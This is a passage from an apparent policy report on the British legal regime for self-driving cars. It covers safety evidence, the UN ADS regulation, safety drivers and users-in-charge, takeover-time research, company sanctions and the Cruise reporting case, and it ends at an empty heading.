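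Insurance claims provide a partly separate check, because they do not depend on the police recording a crash. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars gave rise to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers. The reductions were almost as large, at 86% and 90%, when the study compared Waymo's cars with recent models that have driver assistance. This partly addresses an objection from British insurers to a benchmark that included old cars.

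Reductions this large are good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than ordinary drivers on the streets where they run. They are much weaker evidence about deaths. At the British rate, human drivers would cause only 0.3 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet no safer than they are could easily drive that far without a death. The comparison group is also wrong for the British standard, because it includes drunk and distracted drivers. The Department concludes only that current vehicles seem to do better than an average driver, and warns that one company's results may not apply to another. Wayve, whose software drives London's first robotaxis, will have to produce its own evidence.

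The London Assembly Transport Committee was "unconvinced" that American results would apply to London's complex roads. In evidence to the committee, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims. Other witnesses described cars that hesitated, moved unexpectedly or dealt badly with emergency services, which is relevant to principles 5 and 8. The London Assembly's *How safe are robocabs* also reports sceptics' objections that like-for-like comparisons with human drivers are misleading and that the vehicles have driven too few miles.

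The second objection holds for deaths but no longer for injuries. The doubt about London is better founded, because American drivers cause about 12 deaths per billion miles, more than twice the British figure. A fleet could halve the American rate and still be no safer than the average British driver. Waymo's reductions are much bigger than half, so it would probably still be safer than British drivers, but by less than the American percentages suggest.

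### The UN regulation on automated driving systems

Since miles driven cannot alone prove in advance that a vehicle is safe enough, regulators will rely largely on a reasoned argument from the manufacturer. A new UN regulation sets the form of that argument. A forum of the UN's Economic Commission for Europe adopted it on 24 June 2026 (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026), and it covers systems from Level 3 upwards (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Britain will apply it at the type approval stage.

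The manufacturer must write a safety case, which consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that the car will stop for a person who steps into the road at night on a street with a 30 mph limit. The argument would explain why the car's sensors and software can do this, and the evidence might come from simulations, track tests and road trials. The manufacturer must also show that its simulations are credible. The safety case as a whole must support the conclusion that the system poses no "unreasonable risk".

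The company must also have a safety management system, meaning formal processes for finding and controlling risks throughout the product's life, and an auditor must check it. Manufacturers must monitor and report how their vehicles perform on the road, and each vehicle must store safety data that the authorities can examine (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). Uber's self-driving division had no formal safety plan in 2018, so it would have failed the audit regardless of how well its software performed.

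Like the British statement, the regulation sets a competent and careful human driver as the minimum standard, but it leaves manufacturers to explain how they apply it. Draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, would let a company model a reference driver, assess a set of behaviours or combine the two, and treats no method as better in principle. Companies would have to allow for national differences. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that Britain proposed similar wording on 31 May.

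This flexibility suits a technology that engineers build in very different ways, but it also gives each company a large say in the standard it has to meet. Some respondents to the 2025 call for evidence thought the British plans relied too heavily on manufacturers' safety cases without enough independent scrutiny, and compared them unfavourably with the regulation of medicines. This criticism will be a serious one unless the approval authorities employ people who can find flaws in a manufacturer's argument. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the UN rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) described them as a beginning, not a final endorsement of the technology.

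In a formal treaty notice on 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of draft Regulation No. 185. Unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. UN News had reported in June that it would enter into force in about a month. Once it takes effect, a manufacturer could seek type approval under it, but a car with that approval would still need authorisation under the 2024 Act to drive itself on a British road.

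## The person in the driving seat

Authorisation will also change the legal position of the person in the driving seat. In a car without authorisation, that person is the driver, must watch the road and can go to prison if their inattention kills somebody. In an authorised car with its self-driving feature on, they will be a user-in-charge and may look away. Nobody in Britain is a user-in-charge yet. In June, Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), of the law firm DAC Beachcroft, noted that ministers had not listed any vehicle as self-driving even under the older 2018 Act.

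### The trialling code

A company needs no permit to test a self-driving car on a British road, as the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Vehicles Trialling* (2026) confirms. It needs special permission only if the vehicle breaks the rules on construction or lighting. The law requires a roadworthy vehicle, insurance, and a driver, who may be outside the car but must be ready, able and willing to resume control.

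The Department for Transport's *Code of Practice* (2023) adds guidance on running trials. Under the code, a safety driver must watch both the road and the car's systems, and must be able to step in even when the car gives no warning. The driver is responsible for safe operation at all times, in both manual and automated mode. The Department also wrote that responsibility for running a trial safely "always rests with those organising the trial". The driver and the organiser can both be responsible, but the driver's responsibility is backed by well-known criminal offences, while most of the organiser's duties are recommendations.

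Those recommendations cover much of what went wrong at Uber in 2018. Companies should train safety drivers on closed tracks, especially in taking back control, and avoid people whose driving history suggests a risk. They should guard against fatigue, perhaps by limiting hours, though the Department gave no figure. They should also be able to detect distraction, and should "consider" a second person in the car. If the safety driver ignores a request to take over, the car should be able to slow down, stop or reach a safer place.

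The ban on watching a screen unconnected with the journey still applies when the software is driving. The Department also wants safety drivers to keep looking where a normal driver would look, to avoid unsettling other road users.

Each car should also carry a recorder that can show who or what was controlling it. It should log the braking, the steering and the time of every human intervention at least ten times a second. The Department suggests keeping at least 30 seconds of data from before a collision and 15 seconds from after it, recorded 50 times a second. If the safety driver were prosecuted, these logs would probably be the main evidence against them, and might also be the main evidence in their defence.

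A company that ignores the code commits no offence, but a court may take the failure into account when deciding liability. Following the code does not guarantee immunity. The Department for Transport revised the code, *Trialling automated vehicle technologies in public* (2019), again on 24 June 2026 to "simplify and clarify safety driver requirements", according to its update history. The British standards body BSI's specification for trials, *Assuring the operational safety of automated vehicle testing and trials*, also requires companies to show that a safety driver's means of overriding the system is dependable enough to count as a safety measure. It is harder to establish whether the driver is equally dependable, but experiments provide some evidence.

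### Which offences a safety driver can commit

Careless driving falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. Dangerous driving falls far below that standard, and its danger would be obvious to such a driver. Neither offence requires intent to harm. The Road Traffic Offenders Act 1988, as amended, sets the maximum sentences.

| Offence | Maximum sentence | Safety driver, now | User-in-charge while the car drives itself, once the scheme is in force |
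|---|---|---|---|
| Careless driving | Unlimited fine (£5,000 in Scotland) | Yes | No |
| Causing serious injury by careless driving | 2 years | Yes | No |
| Causing death by careless driving | 5 years | Yes | No |
| Dangerous driving | 2 years | Yes | No |
| Causing serious injury by dangerous driving | 5 years | Yes | No |
| Causing death by dangerous driving | Life | Yes | No |
| Using a hand-held phone | £1,000 fine (£2,500 in a lorry or bus) | Yes | Probably yes |
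| Drink-driving | 6 months | Yes | Yes |
| Using an automated vehicle in a dangerous state | 2 years | No | Yes |
| Causing death by using one in a dangerous state | Life | No | Yes |

A phone offence carries six penalty points. A driver who is using a hand-held phone when the car hits somebody may face the more serious charge of dangerous driving, because prosecutors accept that avoidable distraction can count as dangerous driving. The maximum sentence for causing death by dangerous driving rose from 14 years to life in June 2022, and a conviction now brings a driving ban of at least five years.

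A safety driver who has not touched the controls for an hour would probably fail if they argued that they were not driving. Judges in the older cases considered whether a person was using the driver's controls to direct the car's movement, but they were not thinking about software. The English driver who sat in the passenger seat while Autopilot steered pleaded guilty, although a guilty plea does not settle the point for other courts.

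A more promising defence is that a careful and competent driver in the same seat would not have noticed the danger in time either. Automation complacency is no excuse by itself, because the courts compare the defendant with an attentive driver, not a typical one. But if attentive people often fail to catch the software's mistakes, missing one is weaker evidence of carelessness than missing a hazard in an ordinary car.

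### London's supervised robotaxis

Drivers in London have been in this position with paying passengers since 3 September 2026. According to The Next Web's *Uber and Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*, Uber owns and operates the Ford Mustang Mach-Es and Wayve supplies the driving software. In August, Transport for London approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, and kept powers to monitor the service and enforce its rules. TaxiPoint's *Wayve autonomous vehicles handed private hire operators licence by TfL* reports that the operator, driver and vehicle must all be licensed by the same authority, and that the cars run under the trialling code.

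Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren't coming to London this year*, counted 12 cars at the launch, on an app with 45,000 other licensed drivers. CBS News, in *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel* (2026), reported 15 that week. Wayve (2026) announced that passengers can travel anywhere in London except to and from the airports, at the normal fare, and can switch to an ordinary car before the robotaxi arrives.

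The drivers seem to supervise in different ways. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) described a driver whose hands rested on his lap through turns, pedestrian crossings and roadworks. A Bloomberg journalist, whom Popa quotes, rode with one whose hands hovered over the steering wheel. No statute specifies where a safety driver's hands must be. After a collision, a court would ask whether a careful and competent driver would have kept their hands closer to the wheel, and the prosecution could point out that Uber told its safety drivers in Arizona to hold theirs just above it.

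The Next Web notes that the trial cannot test the economics, since a car with a paid driver costs about as much to run as a minicab. It can still produce evidence about safety, which Siddartha Khastgir called the trial's immediate value in the University of Warwick's *Professor Siddartha Khastgir, Head of Safe Autonomy at WMG, comments*. That evidence depends partly on the drivers, because a log of interventions shows the mistakes they noticed, and a mistake nobody noticed may leave no trace unless something goes wrong.

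Removing the driver requires Transport for London's consent. In October the London Assembly Transport Committee reported that Transport for London had promised guidance on how it would decide but given no date. Transport for London's approval runs until about August 2027, so unless a permit is granted sooner, a licensed driver will remain legally responsible in each of these cars until then.

### Who will count as a user-in-charge

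Section 46 of the 2024 Act sets three conditions for a person to be the user-in-charge. The vehicle must be authorised and have an authorised feature designed for use with a user-in-charge. That feature must be switched on. The person must be in the vehicle and in a position to control it, but not controlling it.

A front-seat passenger who cannot reach the controls is not a user-in-charge, nor is anyone supervising from an office. A user-in-charge who takes the wheel stops being one as soon as they do so. The definition does not require the person to be licensed, sober or awake, so a drunk person in the driving seat can be a user-in-charge, though they are liable under a different section.

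### The immunity and its limits

Under section 47, a person cannot be guilty of an offence for how a car drove itself while they were its user-in-charge, including its speed, steering, and use of signals and lights. Section 52 extends this immunity to conduct that would bring a penalty charge, such as driving in a bus lane. The immunity does not cover the person's own condition or qualifications.

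The protection can also continue after the person takes control. Suppose the software pulls out in front of a motorcyclist, and the user-in-charge grabs the wheel and brakes but cannot avoid the collision. They stopped being a user-in-charge when they took control of the car. They still commit no offence if the collision results from what the car did earlier, and does not also result from their own driving falling below the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver in those circumstances. Somebody who swerves onto a crowded pavement when braking would have been enough could lose the protection.

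Parliament listed four exceptions in section 48:

- The car has properly issued a transition demand and the time to respond has run out.
- The user-in-charge chooses to get out and leaves the car illegally parked or stopped.
- The car enters a road or zone without somebody paying the toll or charge.
- The feature is working outside its authorised places or conditions because the user-in-charge deliberately interfered with the car's equipment, or knew that somebody else had.

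The last exception is narrow. The user-in-charge keeps the immunity if a software fault makes the feature switch itself on in the wrong town. Under section 51, they also keep it if they could not reasonably have known that ministers had suspended the car's authorisation.

A defendant has to prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that no transition demand had expired. When a defendant has to prove something, they usually need to show only that it is more likely than not. But the proof will be in the car's data, which the manufacturer may hold. The manufacturer may prefer the conclusion that the human was driving, so the case could depend on whether the defendant can get the data.

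### The duties that remain

Section 49 treats the user-in-charge as the driver for every purpose the immunity does not cover. They must have insurance, a roadworthy car and a licence, be fit to drive, wear a seat belt, make sure that children under 14 wear theirs, and stop and give their details after a collision. The section does not treat the car's own behaviour as theirs.

A user-in-charge who is over the limit is guilty of drink-driving, because section 49 treats them as driving. Causing death by careless driving while drunk carries up to life in prison, but section 54 classes it as an offence arising from the way a vehicle is driven. If an authorised car kills a pedestrian while its user-in-charge is drunk, the maximum sentence is therefore apparently six months, because the alcohol had no effect on how the software drove. The position is very different if the car asks them to take over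 and they fail to respond, or take over and crash.

The law on phones is less clear. Holding one is arguably not part of the way a vehicle is driven, in which case the ban still applies to a user-in-charge. In April 2022 the government announced that people in self-driving cars could watch films on the built-in screen but still could not use a hand-held phone. The Highway Code has included these rules since July 2022. It allows people to turn their attention away from the road, but not to leave the driving seat or become so distracted that they cannot take over when the car prompts them. Section 50 lets ministers change how existing traffic law applies to a user-in-charge, so they could relax the ban on phones or tighten the rules on other distractions.

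These rules came out of a consultation, *Rules on safe use of automated vehicles on GB roads*, which aimed to balance what drivers can fairly delegate to the car against their remaining duty to respond. This boundary is hard enough to explain that the Department for Transport commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to test draft wording on drivers, as the Department's *The Highway code Update cognitive testing report* describes.

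### When the car asks for help

The 2024 Act does not fix how long a user-in-charge will have to respond to a transition demand. Each authorisation will set the time, under regulations that ministers have yet to write. The only detailed rules in force for cars that drive themselves are in UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping. Under that regulation, the car must make its warning more insistent within four seconds. If nobody responds, it must wait at least ten seconds from the start of the warning before slowing to a stop, unless there is a severe failure. It should normally brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared.

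A car is travelling at 70 mph on a motorway towards roadworks that its software cannot handle. It covers 313 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² takes nearly eight more seconds and another 122 metres. The user-in-charge has three broad options.

If the user takes the wheel after four seconds, they immediately become responsible for their driving, like any other driver. If they do nothing, they lose their immunity after ten seconds. If the car then stops in a live lane, as its design may require, they could be guilty of stopping illegally on a motorway, and perhaps of careless or dangerous driving for failing to take control. But if the car doesn't slow down and hits a worker, section 48 restores the immunity, provided the car broke its requirements for dealing safely with an unresponsive user. The defendant needs to produce only some evidence of this breach, which the prosecution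 must then disprove beyond reasonable doubt.

The third possibility is that they try to respond but take 12 seconds. They lose their immunity for the last two seconds, but a prosecutor would still have to prove an offence. A jury in a careless driving case would consider what a careful and competent driver could have done in that position.

### The new offences

Section 53 makes it an offence to use a vehicle on a road or in another public place when nobody is in a position to control it, or to let somebody else do so. The offence does not apply to an authorised no-user-in-charge vehicle on a journey that a licensed operator oversees. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, five years if the vehicle causes serious injury, and life if it causes a death. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the vehicle drove badly. Defendants have a defence if they prove that they did not know the relevant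 facts and could not reasonably have known them.

The offence would apply to a user-in-charge who climbs into the back for a nap. Under section 49, that person still counts as the driver until somebody else takes over or the feature switches off. Because they are no longer in a position to control the car, they also no longer meet the definition of a user-in-charge, on which the section 47 immunity depends.

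Section 54 deals with people who use the feature in an unfit car. It applies if the danger posed by the car's condition would have been obvious to a competent and careful user when the feature was switched on. Thick snow over the sensors or a badly secured roof load might qualify, but a tyre that bursts without warning an hour later would not. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment for causing death in this way and five years for causing serious injury.

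The same section creates an offence for people outside the vehicle. Under existing law in England and Wales, it is a crime to endanger road users by interfering with a vehicle, a sign or traffic equipment, or by putting something in the road. If that interference makes an authorised vehicle commit a traffic infraction that kills or seriously injures somebody, the maximum sentence will be 14 years. Someone who hides a stop sign from a robotaxi's cameras could therefore face a longer sentence than the person who sat in the car. This offence does not extend to Scotland. Neither section 53 nor section 54 is in force.

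### Can people supervise a car that drives well?

The trialling code depends on safety drivers noticing rare mistakes. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton asked people to monitor a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and watch for vehicles that had stopped dangerously at junctions. As the drive went on, participants missed more of the hazards and reacted more slowly to those they noticed. They also found the work demanding, which suggests that they missed hazards despite trying to spot them.

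A driver supervising an automated car can be watching the road and still crash. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten, Gustavsson and colleagues had 76 people supervise very reliable automation in cars on a test track. After about half an hour, the car ahead moved aside to reveal a rubbish bag or a stationary vehicle in the lane, and the automation did not react. The experimenters had explained the system's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the object. They seem to have expected the car to avoid it.

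The true figure on a public road could be lower, because each person met only one such surprise and people on a test track may trust the experimenters to keep them safe. Still, the result is a problem for the criminal law, because a safety driver whose eyes were on the road might fail to brake without being careless in any ordinary sense. A jury that had never heard of the experiment would probably find that hard to believe.

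Monitoring systems help, but people adapt to them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded American research body, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month. In a little over 12,000 miles on Autopilot, they triggered 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. Many of these warnings went to people who had a hand on the wheel, so the figure overstates inattention. More worryingly, drivers learned how long they had before a warning became serious, and timed their other activities to fit.

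These were private motorists, whereas London's safety drivers are trained professionals who could lose their licences. They also have more to watch. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, told CBS News that London has more than ten times as many cyclists and pedestrians as cities like San Francisco, and more than ten times as much roadwork. Wolmar overtook one test car that had stopped in a one-way street because its software could not determine whether a car being parked was in its way. Software that gets stuck like this gives the safety driver regular reasons to stay involved. Staying involved will probably be harder later, when the software has improved enough to need help only once in a few thousand miles.

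### Can people take over when asked?

A user-in-charge has the easier job in one respect, because they need only respond to an alarm. Zhang, de Winter, Varotto and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving*. People took about 2.7 seconds on average to regain control, but the averages in different experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. People were faster when the situation was urgent, when the warning was audible or vibrated, and when they had practised. They were slower when they had been looking at something else, particularly a device in their hands, which supports the government's distinction between phones and built-in screens.

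The average takeover time is low partly because many experiments give people only a few seconds before a collision, so they measure how fast people react in an emergency. Eriksson and Stanton, in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph without any emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, and were typically slower when they had been reading. A rule based on an average would have given some of them too little time.

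Drivers also need time to drive well again after they take the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson, Lai and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after taking over. At 70 mph a car covers more than a kilometre in that time.

| What people have to do | Time that experiments found | Time that the rules allow |
|---|---|---|
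| Notice the automation's mistake and correct it without an alarm | Some never did, even with their eyes on the road | None |
| Take hold of the controls after an alarm | About 2.7 seconds on average; up to 25.7 in a calm situation | At least 10 seconds under UN Regulation No. 157 |
| Steer steadily again | 35 to 40 seconds | No separate allowance |

Ten seconds is therefore enough for most people, but not all, to take the controls, and it is well short of what they need to recover fully. Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where nobody can be hurt and participants know that something is going to happen. People in real cars might do worse if they are an hour into a film on a quiet motorway, or better if they have used the same car for years. British regulators would learn more from the first authorised cars than from another simulator study, if manufacturers have to report how long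 each handover took.

### Does the immunity end when the human is least ready?

A critic could say that the scheme allows people to stop paying attention and then returns responsibility to them at the worst possible moment. A transition demand usually comes when the car has met something it cannot handle and the person has just been doing something else. Elish's complaint about how regulators certify autopilots applies here too.

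The reply is fairly convincing for the person who ignores the demand. They keep the immunity throughout the response period. If they fail to respond, the car must still deal with the situation safely, and they are protected from prosecution for its failure to do so. The main difference from a safety driver's job is that the law does not rely on a startled person to prevent a crash. Without some penalty for ignoring the demand, people would have less reason to stay awake, and more cars would stop in motorway lanes.

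The criticism has more force for the person who obeys promptly. Somebody who takes the wheel after three seconds gives up the immunity for their own driving seven seconds earlier than somebody who waits until the end. For the next half-minute, they may steer badly because of the handover itself. Section 47 protects them from the consequences of what the car did, but if they drift into the next lane by steering badly, the law treats them like any other careless driver. A jury may be sympathetic, and the careful and competent standard lets it consider the circumstances, but this protection is less certain than an immunity.

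Ministers could not easily solve this with their section 50 powers, because those cover how the law applies to a user-in-charge, and a person who has taken the wheel is no longer one. They can instead reduce the problem through the authorisation rules. UN Regulation No. 157 already requires a car to give notice of a planned event, such as a motorway exit, early enough to stop beforehand if nobody responds. A British rule could go further and require a minute's warning for planned handovers, with the car steering until the person is ready. The short deadline would then apply only to unexpected events. If those turned out to be common on a road, it would be better to refuse the car authorisation there.

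## The duties and penalties of manufacturers and operators

When an authorised car drives itself badly, most of the responsibility passes from the person in the driving seat to two kinds of company, the authorised self-driving entity and the licensed operator. No company holds either role yet.

| Rules for companies | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Corporate manslaughter and health and safety law | In force |
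| Automated passenger services permits | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Civil sanctions against permit holders | Enacted, not in force |
| The two company roles, with their notices, penalties and offences | Enacted, not in force |
| Incident inspectors | Enacted, not in force |
| Maximum penalties, data retention, rules for remote staff | Under consideration |

### Where one company's duty ends

Under section 6, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for ensuring that the car continues to pass the self-driving test. The duty lasts as long as the authorisation, so a company may have to correct its software years after selling a car, for example if highway authorities introduce a new kind of junction.

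The UK government suggested in its call for evidence how ministers might decide whether a company is fit for this role. They could look for criminal convictions and ask for a documented safety management system that gives named people defined duties. They would also check that the company could pay any penalties and fund updates throughout the car's life. A small company might be able to rely on an overdraft or insurance instead of cash reserves. If the company still collapses, ministers can suspend or withdraw the authorisation by publishing a notice. Owners of its user-in-charge cars would then have to drive them like any other car.

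The licensed operator has to detect and respond to problems during a journey, such as a breakdown, an unsafe load or a passenger who falls ill. Section 53 will make it a crime to run a driverless service without a licensed operator's oversight. Ministers have yet to write the licensing regulations and will have to decide how much to demand of operators when there are no staff on board. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard no convincing proposals for protecting passengers who suffer an assault, a medical emergency or coercion.

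One company may hold both roles. Where two companies are involved, fault depends on what went wrong. For example, if a driverless taxi blocks a bus lane for half an hour, the authorised self-driving entity is at fault if the software stopped the taxi there for no good reason. The operator is at fault if the taxi had a flat tyre and reported it, but nobody in the operator's control room responded.

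In many cases, both the authorised self-driving entity and the operator will have contributed to a traffic infraction. Ministers can act against the entity for any infraction unless the operator's breach of its licensing rules "wholly caused" it. If both companies contributed, ministers can pursue the entity for the infraction and the operator for its own breach. If the operator made a mistake that broke none of its rules, the entity is still responsible. Under these provisions, at least one company is responsible for every infraction.

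The rules are harsher on the authorised self-driving entity when ministers consider suspending the car's authorisation. Under section 8, any traffic infraction is grounds for suspension, even one the operator wholly caused. The entity could appeal by arguing that the suspension was unreasonable.

The scheme has no separate role for suppliers. If London's supervised service became driverless under the full scheme, Wayve might become the authorised self-driving entity and Uber the licensed operator. If a sensor from another company then failed and the car ran a red light, ministers would send their notice to Wayve. They could not send one to the sensor manufacturer, and Wayve would have to recover its losses under its contract with the manufacturer.

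This lets the regulator act without first tracing responsibility through a supply chain. It also puts pressure on the company best placed to choose and check its suppliers. But the people who understand the faulty part may work for a firm that the regulator cannot order to hand over documents. The interview power covers anyone who has done paid work for the regulated company "in whatever capacity", which might include a contractor's engineers, though no court has considered the phrase. Operators who outsource maintenance, data management or remote staff will remain legally responsible for them.

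### Remote staff

Much of a licensed operator's work will happen in control rooms, where staff's legal position depends on what they do. Some will only assist the software, by identifying an unfamiliar object or suggesting a way round an obstruction. The UK government thinks such help should not be critical to safety and the automated driving system should make the final decision. If the car follows a poor suggestion and hits somebody, the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the car's driving.

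Other staff may steer and brake from a distance. The call for evidence described three possible uses for remote driving: moving a broken-down vehicle to the roadside, helping it past something the software cannot handle, and routinely driving part of a journey, such as the streets between a lorry depot and a motorway. The first two would take place at low speed, partly because of the delay in the video link. During a delay of a quarter of a second, a vehicle travels 3.4 metres at 30 mph but only about half a metre at 5 mph.

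A remote driver would probably count as a driver in ordinary criminal law, and has no immunity because they cannot be a user-in-charge. Once the remote driver has switched the self-driving feature off, the vehicle can no longer commit a traffic infraction. A remote driver who sees the road with a delay could therefore be prosecuted for careless driving, while the operator faced only scrutiny of its licence. Elish's warning about blaming the nearest human applies to remote drivers as much as to safety drivers.

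Section 1 stops companies from using remote staff to make up for poor software, because its rule against human monitoring also covers people outside the vehicle. A car that is safe only because someone in an office is watching its cameras, ready to brake, would fail the self-driving test.

The government has asked how many vehicles one remote assistant should support, and what training and working hours the staff should have. It has not yet proposed figures. The ratio affects safety because staff who support too many vehicles may respond late and, as the Law Commissions feared, staff may become bored if they get too few calls.

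### Why driving badly is not an offence for the company

Software could drive so badly that a human who drove the same way would be guilty of causing death by dangerous driving, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison. For the company, the same driving would still be a traffic infraction and a matter for the regulator.

In its call for evidence, the UK government gave the Law Commissions' reasons for this, which were that prosecutions can be expensive and slow, and their outcomes uncertain. A more basic reason is that a software fault may recur in every car running the same version, so an order to correct the software protects more people than a conviction for a single collision. The regulator will also depend on companies to report their own infractions, and they would have less reason to do so if each report could lead to a trial.

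Families of people killed by these vehicles may still find this inadequate, because a minister will decide the company's penalty instead of a judge, and a court will hear the evidence in public only if the company appeals or faces another charge. The Law Commissions wanted to spare a blameless user-in-charge the public condemnation of a conviction. This part of the scheme also spares the company, which may deserve that condemnation if it put carelessly made software on the road.

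The scheme uses criminal law mainly against companies that mislead the regulator. *Safety Monitoring Framework*, by the British transport research company TRL, likewise reserves prosecution for misrepresenting or withholding data and applies regulatory sanctions to everything else.

### The enforcement ladder

Before deciding on a sanction, ministers can investigate by issuing notices to a company. An information notice requires it to provide documents or data, and an interview notice requires it to produce a person to answer questions. Both can cover current and former workers with no other connection to the UK, such as a software engineer in California. The company must take every reasonable step to make the interviewee attend, by video link if necessary.

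Ignoring a notice or giving false answers is an offence with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors generally cannot use an interviewee's answers, including an engineer's admission of a mistake, against them at a later trial, except for offences such as lying to the regulator. If a company refuses to cooperate, or the matter is urgent, a magistrate (or a sheriff in Scotland) can issue a warrant to search its premises and seize equipment.

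| Measure | When ministers can use it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance notice | A company breaks a requirement, or its vehicle commits a traffic infraction | Orders steps to prevent a repeat |
| Redress notice | As above, if road users suffered loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance | Orders the company to put matters right or compensate people |
| Monetary penalty | As above without the need for loss, or if the company ignores a notice | Imposes a fine, which can grow daily while a failure continues |
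| Variation of authorisation | A requirement or the self-driving test is no longer met, or the vehicle commits an infraction | Changes the conditions, for example by excluding night driving |
| Suspension or withdrawal | As for variation; suspicion is enough for a suspension during an inquiry | Ends authorised self-driving, temporarily or permanently |

The last two rows apply only to the authorised self-driving entity. A licensed operator can lose its licence under separate regulations. Ministers do not have to follow the order of the table. The government said the regulator would first try advice and warnings, then consider how serious the incident was, what caused it, and whether the company had failed before.

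A redress notice could suit the case of the taxi in the bus lane. No insurer would pay hundreds of bus passengers for half an hour's delay, but the regulator could order the company to compensate the bus operator. Anyone awarded money in a notice can recover it as a debt.

Companies can argue their case before ministers impose any of these measures. In an urgent case, ministers may suspend an authorisation first and hear the company afterwards. The company can then appeal to a tribunal, for example on the ground that the infraction never happened.

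Suspension also affects people who have done nothing wrong. While it lasts, anyone who knowingly switches on the feature in a suspended car is no longer a user-in-charge and loses the immunity. A driverless taxi fleet would have to stop. Ministers might reasonably hesitate to suspend the cars of 100,000 private owners because of one fatal collision. They could instead vary the authorisation, keeping the feature available on motorways while banning it in the conditions that caused the crash.

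The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency and the Vehicle Certification Agency will probably share responsibility for regulating vehicles in use. The Vehicle Certification Agency will also authorise them, so its staff may have to decide whether they should have rejected a car they approved. Both agencies belong to the Department for Transport, which also wants the industry to grow. Its call for evidence estimated that the industry could be worth up to £42 billion by 2035. The yearly public report may reveal some reluctance to act, but only afterwards.

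### False or missing safety information

Section 24 makes it an offence for a regulated company, or one applying to become regulated, to give ministers false or misleading information relevant to safety, or to fail to provide safety information that the rules require. Information is relevant if it would change a reasonable observer's view of how safely the vehicle is likely to travel. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone, but the company has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Anyone who destroys or alters the information to keep the truth from ministers also commits an offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for an individual and an unlimited fine for a company.

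An aggravated offence under section 25 applies if somebody later dies or suffers serious injury. The prosecution must show that honest information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident, and that such an incident then happened. Suppose a company tells the regulator that its cars reliably detect wheelchair users at night, although its own tests show otherwise, and one of the cars then kills a wheelchair user after dark. The prosecution would not have to prove that the regulator would have kept the car off the road. The company has a defence if it proves that its earlier offence no longer had any significant effect on the risk. The maximum sentence is 14 years.

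Two groups of people inside the company can also be guilty:

- Regulations may require each company to nominate somebody responsible for its information. If the company commits the offence, that person does too, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions.
- A senior manager is guilty if they agreed to the offence or knowingly allowed it.

Because these people count as having committed the section 24 offence themselves, they could apparently also face the aggravated charge and its longer sentence.

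Section 27 does not cover a senior manager who was merely careless. The same Act is stricter about misleading marketing, where a director whose neglect leads to an offence is guilty along with the company. There seems little reason for a director to risk prison for carelessness about marketing but not about crash data. The nominated person partly fills this gap, but a company could choose someone without the power to make engineers hand over damaging information. Ministers could prevent this by requiring the nominee to be a board member.

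### What Cruise left out

The collision that destroyed the reputation of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, shows why regulators care so much about information. On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard but hit her before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) while she was trapped underneath.

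Cruise met regulators the next day. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm Cruise hired to investigate, later found that more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging. Staff tried to show officials the full video, but a poor internet connection disrupted it, and nobody told the officials what they had missed. The company's first written report to NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, did not mention the dragging either. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators rather than a plan to deceive them.

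California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, on the grounds that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. Cruise stopped its driverless services across the country two days later. The financial penalties came in 2024:

| Authority | Reason | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | Withheld details of the collision | $112,500 |
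| NHTSA | Incomplete crash reports | $1.5 million |
| US Department of Justice | False report intended to influence a federal investigation | $500,000 |

Cruise admitted the federal offence in an agreement that let it avoid a trial if it kept to the terms. All three penalties concerned the reporting and totalled about $2.1 million.

In Britain, the omission from the written report would fit section 24 well. Cruise would struggle to show that it took all reasonable precautions, because so many employees knew the facts. The aggravated offence would not cover the woman's injuries, because she suffered them before Cruise misled anybody. The offence would apply if Cruise had kept quiet about the fault and another of its cars had then dragged somebody else.

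### Are the fines too weak?

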